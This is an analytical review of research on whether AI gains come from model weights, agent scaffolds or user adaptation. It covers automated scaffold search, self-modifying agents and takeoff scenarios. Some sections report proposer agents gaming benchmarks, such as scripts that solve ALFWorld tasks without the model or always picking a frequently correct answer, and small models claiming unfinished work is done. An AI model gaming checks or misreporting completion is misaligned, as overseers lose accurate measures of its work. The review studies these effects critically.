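| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% and 49.6% | 15.7 | 0.65 |
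| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% and 78.4% | 13.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% and 76.4% | 18.4 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% and 80.2% | 20.8 | 1.02 |

The same gain in logits adds fewer percentage points as scores approach 100%, so the spread between scaffolds would narrow somewhat even if scaffolds helped every model equally. If Opus had gained the same 0.83 logits as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its score would have risen from 73.2% to about 86%, a spread of 13 points instead of 4.4. This ceiling effect therefore accounts for a little less than half of the narrowing.

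The choice of runs explains the rest of the trend. The 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a SWE-agent run dated June 20, 2024, four months before Anthropic released new weights under the same name. Without that run, the model's scores range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points or 0.18 logits. That is about the same as the Opus spread, so the trend disappears.

Among the Opus figures, the 73.2% score is for Opus 4 and the others are for Opus 4.5, so the spread also reflects a difference between models. Anthropic's scaffold scored 80.9% with Opus 4.5, and including that result would widen the spread to 7.7 points.

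The range of scores also tends to grow with the number of scaffolds tested. If scaffold scores follow a normal distribution, the range across six scaffolds will be on average 1.5 times as wide as the range across three. The survey lists six open scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only three for Opus. *Coding Agents Have Converged* counted more submissions and found a spread of 29.8 points across nine scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.8 points across eight for Claude Sonnet 4. The second spread is somewhat narrower, but the first again includes the run from June 2024.

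On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the spread between scaffolds does not narrow for newer models. The three newer models in the table have spreads at least as wide as GPT-5's, measured in logits. Among the 20 models with at least three scaffolds, the median spread was 13.6 points. The developers who submit to this leaderboard compete on scaffolds, so its spreads may be wider than those between ordinary products.

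Ceiling effects matter much more at higher scores. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 scored 96.0% with its worst scaffold and 97.7% with its best, a difference of only 1.7 points. In logits, the difference was 0.57, not far below the equivalent for GPT-5's 15.7-point spread on Terminal-Bench. The best scaffold had about two fifths fewer failures than the worst. GLM-5.3's spread was smaller on both scales, and none of the differences between its scaffolds was statistically significant.

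Recent models' scores can still depend on the scaffold when a benchmark leaves room for improvement. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests work on existing websites, changing the scaffold moved the average component score by 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 10.5 for a second model. This result and the crossed experiments on harder tasks make it unlikely that scaffolds are becoming unimportant in general.

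### Scaffold versions and fixed references

All of these results describe differences between runs, and a cause's share of those differences can be far from its share of growth. Bulut's labels widen this gap because they count Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 as different models but every version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, as the same scaffold.

Suppose that every scaffold improves by one logit over two years and that developers run new models only in the new versions. The results would be the same if the scaffolds had not changed and the new models were one logit better. Bulut's formula gives each scaffold a single effect for the whole period, so it attributes the improvement to the models. When a developer resubmits an old model in a better version of the same scaffold, as EPAM did, the improvement goes into the pair term. The improvement doesn't increase the scaffold's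 share in either case.

Model labels can also hide new weights. Bulut removed release dates from model names, which merges the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this affects only models that kept the same name when their weights changed, whereas dropping version numbers from scaffold names affects every scaffold that developers updated.

Keeping the uncleaned names on Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed the shares only slightly, to 87%, 10% and 4%. This result is reassuring for the leaderboard's short history, but it is weak evidence about scaffold progress over several years. Even with version labels, the analysis would need the mixed pairings of a vintage table.

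Running every model in the same reference scaffold measures the models' contribution more directly. Mini-SWE-agent is about a hundred lines of Python, and its makers publish a ranking of models that all use it. In one version of that ranking, reproduced by Willison, the top three included Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% and Gemini 3 Flash at 75.8%. Terminus 2 is the reference scaffold for Terminal-Bench. Bulut estimated the effects of 25 models without using any Terminus 2 runs, and these estimates had a 0.95 correlation with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. This suggests that a reference scaffold ranks models much as other scaffolds do.

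Testing models on a reference scaffold can still understate how well they perform. In the estimates by Ge and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2 rank 58th and 59th of 72 scaffolds. The exact ranks are not very informative, because 46 of the scaffolds appear only once and Claude Code ranks even lower. But both reference scaffolds are simple by design, and better ones exist for most models.

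Scores in these scaffolds have risen quickly. According to Guo and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score in Terminus 2 rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex, a gain of 1.2 logits, while the best score in any scaffold rose from 49.6% to 78.4%, a gain of 1.3 logits. The best scaffold's advantage over Terminus 2 therefore hardly changed, and almost all of the growth between these two models also appears with the scaffold held fixed.

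The comparison covers only two models from one company over a few months. Developers may also have tested GPT-5 in scaffolds newer than the model itself, which would hide some scaffold progress. And a reference scaffold stays fixed only if its developers don't revise it. Dan and colleagues used version 2.4.6 of mini-SWE-agent, so even this minimal program has been revised repeatedly.

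## Experiments that freeze the weights and improve the scaffold

If training stopped, developers could still improve scaffolds, and AI agents could do much of that work. Several research groups have tried this on a small scale. They freeze a model's weights, let an agent rewrite the software around the model for many rounds, and record how much the score rises.

### The search loop

Most of these systems repeat the same steps. A coding agent, called the proposer, reads the code of earlier scaffolds and the records of their failures, then writes a changed version. The frozen model uses this new scaffold to attempt a fixed group of tasks, called the search set. The system saves the code with its score before starting the next round. After the last round, the researchers select the scaffold with the highest score on the search set.

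The best scaffold's score on the tasks used to select it is usually too high, because the winner is partly lucky. Suppose 60 scaffolds are equally good and each has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. They would solve 50 on average, but the best of them would typically solve about 62. Researchers therefore have to check the gain on tasks not used in the search. They also have to compare the new scaffold with the old one given the same amount of computation, since the new one may score higher only because it lets the model make more attempts.

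### An agent that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with benchmark tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent used a frozen model, the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It started with only a command line and an editor that could overwrite whole files but not single lines.

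The system keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code. In each round it picks a parent from the archive with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where α is the agent's success rate and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has offspring. Once the better agent has nine, its advantage is almost gone. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's failed attempts and proposes one general improvement, which the parent then programs into a copy of itself. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it still works, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.

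After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Progress was uneven, and twice an ancestor of the final agent did worse than its parent. When the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, early gains tapered off and the score reached 39%. Without the archive, it reached only 23%.

The 11-point gap between 39% and 50% matters most for takeoff because it suggests that better agents were also better at making further improvements. The evidence is thin, since it comes from single runs on SWE-bench and the full version cost more than twice as much as the restricted ones. But the gap was similar on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, where the same comparison gave 38% against 28%.

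The search did not outperform OpenHands, an agent people had already built, which solved 51% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. Many of the search's discoveries were familiar, such as editing by line, retrying after an empty answer, and having a model choose among several attempts. Extra attempts use more computation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. They did not test the starting agent with several attempts and the same method of choosing among them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better design.

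They did test whether the improvements carried over to other models.

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| **Polyglot** | | |
| o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
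| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the evolved agent helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the older model it evolved with. The two models did equally well in the starting scaffold, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.5 points higher in the evolved one, so a tester who used only the starting scaffold would have missed the benefit of the new weights. But the simple mini-SWE-agent also solved 52.8% of the full benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so most of the model's 40-point gain came from fixing an unusually poor starting scaffold. On Polyglot, the gain nearly disappeared with other models, presumably because the search had mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

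Some of the gain also carried over to new kinds of tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

### Faster searches and stronger starting points

By 2026, better coding agents had made scaffold search much faster. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to propose new scaffolds. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and took a few hours. The agent could search the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier candidate, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. On a text classification task, the median candidate scored 50.0% when the agent had the complete logs and 34.9% when it had summaries instead.

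Text classification produced the clearest improvement. The frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, had to sort legal cases, symptoms and chemical products into categories after reading labelled examples. The best hand-built scaffold averaged 40.9% on test questions, while the one found by the search method Meta-Harness averaged 48.6%. The Meta-Harness scaffold added only 11,400 tokens of context, compared with 50,800 for the hand-built one, so longer inputs can't explain the gain. Meta-Harness needed four evaluations to match what the next-best search method achieved in 60. But on nine datasets that the search had never used, its scaffold's lead over the hand-built one shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9.

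In mathematics, Lee and colleagues searched for a better way to retrieve solved problems as examples. The method they found raised the average score of five models, four of which were not used in the search, from 34.1% to 38.8% on 200 new olympiad-level problems. But a standard retrieval method reached 38.1%, only 0.7 percentage points less.

The gains were also small on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the search began with strong scaffolds built by people. The score rose from 74.7% to 76.4% with Opus 4.6 and from 33.7% to 37.6% with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The Opus gain amounts to one or two of the 89 tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for both searching and scoring.

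*HELIX* (2026) also began from a capable starting point and reports a similar result. Only 2 of its 64 evolved scaffolds beat the original, and 23 solved no tasks. The best solved 52 of 100 tasks, compared with 50 for the original, and with that many candidates, luck alone could easily produce a two-task lead. Together, the 65 scaffolds, including the original, solved 79 different tasks, but running the original 65 times would probably also have solved more tasks than a single run.

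### Better design or more attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffold search with simpler methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the same budget of five rounds for each. The table shows how the methods performed without feedback on whether their attempts had passed the benchmark's tests.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
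|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original scaffold | 69.9% | 75.3% | 59.4% | 68.2% |
| Independent attempts, with the model choosing one | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| Repeated revision of one answer | 73.0% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 69.3% |
| One scaffold revised for all tasks | 71.4% | 69.7% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 76.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

Five independent attempts solved more tasks than five rounds of improving a shared scaffold. This was also true when the methods could use the test results: independent attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks, while the revised scaffold solved 69.7% in one attempt and 79.0% in five.

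This comparison is somewhat unfair to scaffold search, because five rounds is a short run and a better scaffold would keep helping on later tasks, whereas repeated attempts use the same resources every time. But after five rounds the shared scaffold was hardly better than the original, so there was little improvement to carry over to later tasks.

Search did better on long, unfamiliar games that give frequent feedback. With equal budgets, revising the scaffold for each game beat repeatedly revising the play by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. AI research is also long and unfamiliar, but its feedback is often slow and ambiguous, which makes it harder to tell a good change from a bad one. Choosing the best scaffold can be difficult even on short tasks. In *TTHE* (2026), a system that evolves scaffolds without seeing the correct answers, the chosen scaffolds solved 25 of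 50 database questions, while the best available candidates would have solved 32.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gains from scaffold search into three parts. They ran the original scaffold with as much computation as the evolved one used, and they ran the evolved scaffold with its benchmark-specific shortcuts removed. If *S* is the score on the search set, then

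extra computation = *S*(original, more computation) − *S*(original),

overfitting = *S*(evolved) − *S*(evolved, no shortcuts),

remainder = *S*(evolved, no shortcuts) − *S*(original, more computation).

Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and search method with significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on real improvement, because the AI agent that looked for shortcuts and the person who checked its work may have missed some.

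Some shortcuts were blatant. For the two smallest models, the proposer wrote programs for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, that completed every search task without calling the model. On a mathematics benchmark, the same multiple-choice option was correct in 21 of 35 search questions, and all three search methods learned to pick it. Testing on new questions from the benchmark did not expose the problem, because the same option was often correct there too. One small model correctly answered all 53 test questions where that option was right, but only 22 of the other 71.

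These two benchmarks supplied 13 of the 21 combinations, so the 54% partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. In the five combinations from SWE-bench, overfitting accounted for about 5% of the gain on average, and extra computation for about 6%. But two of those five evolved scaffolds did worse than the originals on new tasks, so removing the obvious shortcuts is evidently not enough to show that an improvement is general.

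### How far scaffolds can lift weak models

Scaffolds can make a large difference to small models, which often fail by stopping early or reporting unfinished work as done. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) introduces a scaffold for models small enough to run on a laptop. It inspects the files an agent has produced and rejects a claim of completion if the checks fail. Wang and Huang ran four models on 18 tasks in Mingbird and in each of three other open scaffolds (288 runs). Mingbird averaged 0.886 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405.

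With the smallest model, at about two billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the best other scaffold scored 0.271. In the other scaffolds, 53 of that model's 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. In Mingbird, the three larger models averaged only about 0.09 more than the smallest, so the scaffold had removed most of the advantage of size on these tasks. However, scores were near the maximum, which left little room for larger differences.

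Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and the tasks, and the competing scaffolds were mostly designed for larger models. A cleaner estimate comes from switching off most of Mingbird's completion checks on 18 tasks not used in its design. This lowered the score by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same advice in the prompt did not close the gap, so the gain came from enforcing the rule in software.

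A scaffold can also make decisions that would otherwise be left to the model. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built an agent for a noisy version of the game Battleship. A program that estimated where the ships were and fired at the most likely square won 50.0% of 54 games. Adding a planner, which also chose useful questions to ask, raised the win rate to 74.1% without using a language model. The full agent also monitored its confidence and called a small language model for a new plan on 4.3% of turns, but it won only 53.7% of games. GPT-5 mini won 77.8% without any of this software.

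In this game, good software did about as well as a much better model. But the planner works only for Battleship, and its skill came from the people who wrote it. A scaffold can replace a model when a person or another AI already understands the task well enough to program a solution. This is useful for automating routine work, but less so for research problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

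### Transfer and obsolescence

A scaffold's value after a change of model depends on what the scaffold supplies. In *TTHE*, a scaffold developed with a DeepSeek model raised MiMo V2.5's score from 32% to 56% and GPT-5.5's from 36% to 68% on the same database questions. A scaffold can help many models, including strong ones, when it supplies a tool or procedure that none of them has built in.

*DarwinX* (2026) points out that other scaffold features become redundant when a new model learns the behaviour they used to enforce. Its evolved scaffolds have not yet gone through a change of model, so it is unclear whether developers would have to repeat the search with every release or could keep most of what they had. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites earlier findings that the strongest models gain less from scaffold updates than mid-tier models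 do. The Terminal-Bench results above fit that pattern.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares SWE-bench scores over several model generations for the strongest model in a minimal scaffold and the strongest model in the best scaffold available from outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent, so on this benchmark a good scaffold improved scores more than a new generation of weights did.

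By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two simple tools had overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its best public scaffold. AISI also saw signs that its two trends were converging, but could not tell whether this was because scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the latest models. The last possibility matters for a pause in training, which would give developers time to build those scaffolds.

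### The argument for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that a frozen model puts a limit on improvement through scaffolds. Let quality range from 0 to 1, starting at *V*₀, and let η_*t* be the gain in round *t*. If *V**(*W*) is the highest quality that weights *W* can reach in any scaffold the model can construct, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ *V**(*W*) − *V*₀.

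The gains from successive scaffold improvements have to shrink towards zero, because otherwise their sum would eventually exceed the room left below the frozen model's limit. Raising that limit requires new weights or a new architecture.

The mathematics is simple, and the result depends mainly on the assumption that a ceiling exists, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved. They also assume that a new scaffold can let a frozen model do new tasks, for example when an agent writes a script to test changes it previously couldn't check. They warn that an auditor who looks only for retraining could miss rapid progress below the ceiling.

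The argument doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. Under the earlier uplift formula, a model that can do 80% of a job allows an uplift of at most 5, while one that can do 95% allows at most 20, which is Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder. A modest error in estimating how much of the job the frozen model can do would therefore change the forecast greatly.

The ceiling also applies only to scaffolds that the model can build itself, and people or a stronger model might build better ones. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) notes that Meta-Harness relies on a separate frontier model to find scaffolds for other models, so some of those gains come from moving the frontier model's knowledge into code. If all training stopped, the strongest model would have no stronger model to propose scaffolds for it.

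Ding and colleagues tested something close to that situation by having Claude Opus 4.8 improve its own scaffold. The gain in mathematics came entirely from the multiple-choice shortcut. Extra computation explained 75% of the gain on a test of creative associations, and there was no gain on SWE-bench. These were short searches on only three benchmarks, but the results show little sign of a runaway process.

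Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for a slowdown in two kinds of data. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Claude Sonnet model had four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults. The average gain per round fell from 0.097 to 0.033 for Haiku and from 0.156 to 0.029 for Sonnet. Solved tasks could not improve further, so the average would fall even without a ceiling. The test also kept the scaffold fixed, so it measured repeated revision of an answer rather than repeated improvement of the scaffold. In the second, 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed tended to fall as a session went on, but 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern.

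They propose, but have not run, an experiment that would test the idea directly. One frozen model would attempt the same tasks in four scaffolds: with no tools, with the ability to run tests, with code search as well, and with the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every round would run, even after a success. They would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks solved in at least one of many attempts. If that share levelled off at a higher value with each added ability, scaffolds would be extending what the model can do, but if it levelled off at the same value, they would only be making success more reliable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% can't distinguish between these two effects, because its score doesn't show what the starting agent could have solved with many attempts.

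### A takeoff from scaffolds alone

Scaffolds could drive a takeoff without new weights only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Suppose the first search makes research 10% faster, and each later search adds half as much as the one before on a logarithmic scale. The total speed-up then never exceeds 21%. If each search instead adds nine tenths as much as the last, research eventually becomes about 2.6 times as fast. A runaway process would require gains that did not shrink, at least until the scaffold reached the limit of what the model can do.

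None of these experiments measured that ratio for AI research. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence of compounding, but it started from a scaffold so poor that ordinary engineering would have produced most of the gains. AI companies already use strong scaffolds, and searches that began with strong scaffolds mostly gained a few points or nothing. A takeoff from scaffolds alone therefore looks unlikely with models like those tested. This argument is weaker for future models that could do almost all of AI research, because small improvements in how people use them could have large effects.

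Automatic search could still speed up gains between training runs or during a pause. It takes hours or weeks, so it could find the remaining software improvements quickly, while companies would take much longer to retrain staff and reorganise work. In the earlier example, a frozen model's usefulness kept growing for almost two years. With automatic search, more of that growth would come in the first few months, and the rest would depend mainly on people changing how they work.

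## Experiments that give people different models

Automated scaffold searches leave out the people who use AI. Researchers can measure what people contribute by randomly assigning them different models for the same task, then comparing how they work and how well they do.

### Replaying prompts on another model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with image generators. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce a target picture by describing it in words. The researchers gave each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 automatically rewriting the prompts, and did not tell them which. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice their basic pay. The generators kept no memory of earlier prompts,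 so only the people could learn from one attempt to the next.

The researchers used an image-recognition model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and measured how similar a generated picture was to the target by the cosine of the angle between their lists. They generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of luck. People with DALL-E 3 and no deliberate rewriting of their prompts scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and were more likely to refine an earlier prompt than to start again.

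A few months later, the researchers ran the saved prompts from both groups through both generators. The table shows the gains relative to prompts written for DALL-E 2 and run on DALL-E 2.

| | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues count the change of model first. Running the old prompts on the new generator added 0.0084, or 51% of the total improvement, and switching to the new prompts added another 0.0079. They therefore conclude that users' adaptation produced about half of the improvement. But on the old generator, the new prompts added only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.56). Counting the change of prompts first therefore attributes 0.0020 to the prompts and 0.0144, or 88%, to the model. Averaging the two orders attributes 70% to the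 model. Jahani and colleagues don't report the 88% or the 70%, but both follow from their results.

All of these shares are rough. The gain of 0.0079 from new prompts has a p-value of 0.024, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.015. The interaction of about 0.006 is probably real, though, because the replay compares the two generators on identical prompts and so estimates the model's gain quite precisely. If that estimate is as precise for the new prompts as for the old ones, chance would produce an interaction this large less than 1% of the time.

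The users' new skill at writing longer prompts would therefore have gained them almost nothing if OpenAI had stopped after DALL-E 2. If it had stopped after DALL-E 3, anyone still writing the old kind of prompt could have gained another 0.0079 by adapting. But people develop this kind of skill much faster than organisations adapt. Participants found the better prompts by trial and error in a single sitting, so this source of progress would not last long into a pause.

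Users did much worse when GPT-4 automatically rewrote their prompts, a default feature of DALL-E 3 meant to add detail and improve the pictures. People with this feature beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of the new model's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Since rewriting is part of the scaffold, this is an ecosystem effect of −0.0095, larger in size than the gain from users' adaptation. GPT-4 received the user's words but not the target picture, and it often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. A rewriting tool designed for copying pictures might have helped, so the experiment is weak evidence against automatic prompting in general.

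Some rewriting also affected the main comparison. The researchers could not switch the feature off, so they added a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 not to change the prompts. It still changed 59% of them, though usually less heavily. Without these changes, DALL-E 3 would probably have gained more from both sets of prompts, and the model's share would have been somewhat higher.

### Better results or less effort

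Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how people respond to a better model. The quality of the result is

*Q* = 1 − *e*^(−θ*sx*),

where θ is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the user's effort. Each unit of effort costs *k*, and users choose the effort that maximises *Q* − *kx*, which is

*x** = ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*).

The paper concludes that a better model encourages more effort, but its formula implies this only while θ*s* is less than about 2.7 times *k*. When effort is less burdensome than that, people with a better model try less hard. Suppose *s* is 1, *k* is 0.1, and a new model raises θ from 0.5 to 0.8. The best level of effort falls from 3.2 to 2.6. Quality rises from 0.80 to 0.875, instead of the 0.92 it would have reached with the original effort, because people take part of the gain as saved effort.

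People in the image experiment had little reason to save effort, because everyone had to submit ten prompts and only the best results earned a bonus. Ordinary work often rewards speed, so a study of it needs to measure both time and quality.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. They translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators finished 12.3% sooner and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. The benefit of a better model depended heavily on who used it. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while the faster ones saved only 4.9%.

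### A yearly gain for professionals

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included interpreting test results, evaluating contracts and preparing slides. The 13 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5. For each year newer the model was, people finished about 8% sooner. At that rate, the time for a task halves about every eight years, whereas METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 131 days. The two measures have different units, but the contrast shows that little of the growth in what models can do alone translates into time saved on half-hour tasks in a chat window.

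Everyone used the same website during the same study, so the trial comes close to measuring the model effect with the ecosystem held fixed. However, Merali dated the models by months since November 2022 and counted the group without AI as month zero, so the estimate of 8% a year includes some of the benefit of having any AI at all. The benefit of newer models over older ones may be smaller.

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to more training compute and 44% to better methods (58% and 42% in another passage). The calculation starts from an estimate that ten times the compute reduces the time taken by about 6%. Compute grew about sixfold a year, which implies an annual saving of 4.8%. Subtracting this from the total annual saving of 8.3% leaves 3.5% for methods.

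The data can't support a split this precise. The estimate for compute has a p-value of 0.31, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from a 4% annual increase in task time to a 14% annual reduction, so compute could account for none of the gain or all of it. The estimate of the total gain also includes people without AI, while the compute estimate excludes them, so some of the 44% may simply be the benefit of having AI. Merali also counts user learning in that remainder, but random assignment should have given every model users with similar experience. Even a precise split would divide only the model effect.

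Merali's results show little sign that model progress helps less with agentic tasks than with analysis and writing. Merali uses "agentic" for tasks that require several steps in other software, such as extracting figures from long documents and running statistical tests on them. With an adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the time taken fell by 9.6% per model year on agentic tasks and 10.5% on analysis and writing tasks. Without the adjustment, the figures were 4.8% and 10.7%. The agentic result was not statistically distinguishable from zero in either case.

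There is better evidence that having any AI helped less on agentic tasks. Having AI raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on agentic tasks and by $1.58 a minute on the others (p = 0.043 for the difference). But participants used ordinary chatbots with almost no tools, so they had to carry out the steps in other software themselves. The newest models in the trial were from 2025, but the scaffold was much like that of the original ChatGPT from 2022. An agent that could open the documents and run the tests might have produced a very different result.

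Merali's 2025 registration of the trial also lists solicitors and software engineers, and it lists sixteen AI technologies rather than thirteen. The published results therefore cover only part of the plan, and they leave out software engineers, the occupation that matters most for forecasts of automated AI research.

### When people hold back better models

Merali also had experts grade answers that the models produced on their own for the analysis and writing tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute raised these grades by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so users of the best models would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. People without AI averaged 3.5.

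Wanting to save effort doesn't fully explain this, because a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay. Perhaps people gave the models incomplete instructions or could not recognise an answer better than their own, but the trial was not designed to find the cause. The pattern isn't universal, since translators' grades did rise with better models. Where it occurs, people could raise their grades from about 4.3 to 6 by using the answers differently, without any change to the model's weights.

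In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar loss on exam questions. They randomly gave people either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B to help with multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points, or 5 if they tried each question themselves first. Users often described a question less completely than the benchmark does, and on mathematics they did worse with GPT-4o than it did alone. Users also caught some of Llama's mistakes, which raised its results.

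*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed these data to separate each person's ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with AI. GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of error. The two abilities were related, but at least 38% of the variation in people's ability with AI could not be predicted from their ability when working alone. Staff who are good at a job may therefore need separate practice with AI, even when the model is strong.

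Medical advice is a more extreme case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and what to do. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group.

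More medical knowledge could have raised the models' score by only about five points, while better conversations could have helped far more. Conversations could improve through ecosystem progress, if users learn to describe their symptoms fully, but also through model progress, if a developer trains a model to ask about them.

The size of the loss varies with the kind of work. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 243 programmers different models through either autocomplete or chat. Models with higher benchmark scores saved programmers more time, but the savings were not proportional to the differences in scores. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions using assistants that looked up relevant documents. They did better with an 8-billion-parameter model than with a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter model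 brought no significant further gain, although users rated it most helpful.

These results complicate takeoff forecasts based on uplift. Uplift may rise slowly while people check and rewrite everything the models produce, even as the models improve quickly, then jump when an organisation lets agents finish the work alone. The change in workflow would trigger the jump, but most of the added capability would have come from earlier training.

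### Training the users

Researchers can also hold the model fixed and train people to use it. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students taking an exam to one of three groups: no AI, access to a language model, or access after about ten minutes of training. Students with access but no training did no better than students without AI, and wrote shorter answers. The trained group scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than the group with access but no training.

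Training also raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. Chen and Bao think the benefit came mostly from this wider use rather than from better use by students who would have used AI anyway. If all of it did, the average gain of 0.27 grade points across all students would imply an average gain of 1.8 points, or nearly two full letter grades, among the additional 15% who used the model. More likely, training also helped some students who would have used AI anyway, or chance inflated the estimate. Their confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for either.

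Even so, a ten-minute lesson produced a measurable ecosystem gain without changing the model's weights, and much of that gain may have come from persuading people to use a tool they already had. This kind of gain has a low ceiling because adoption cannot exceed 100%. To learn whether training users becomes more or less valuable as models improve, researchers would have to test both trained and untrained people with an old model and a new one.

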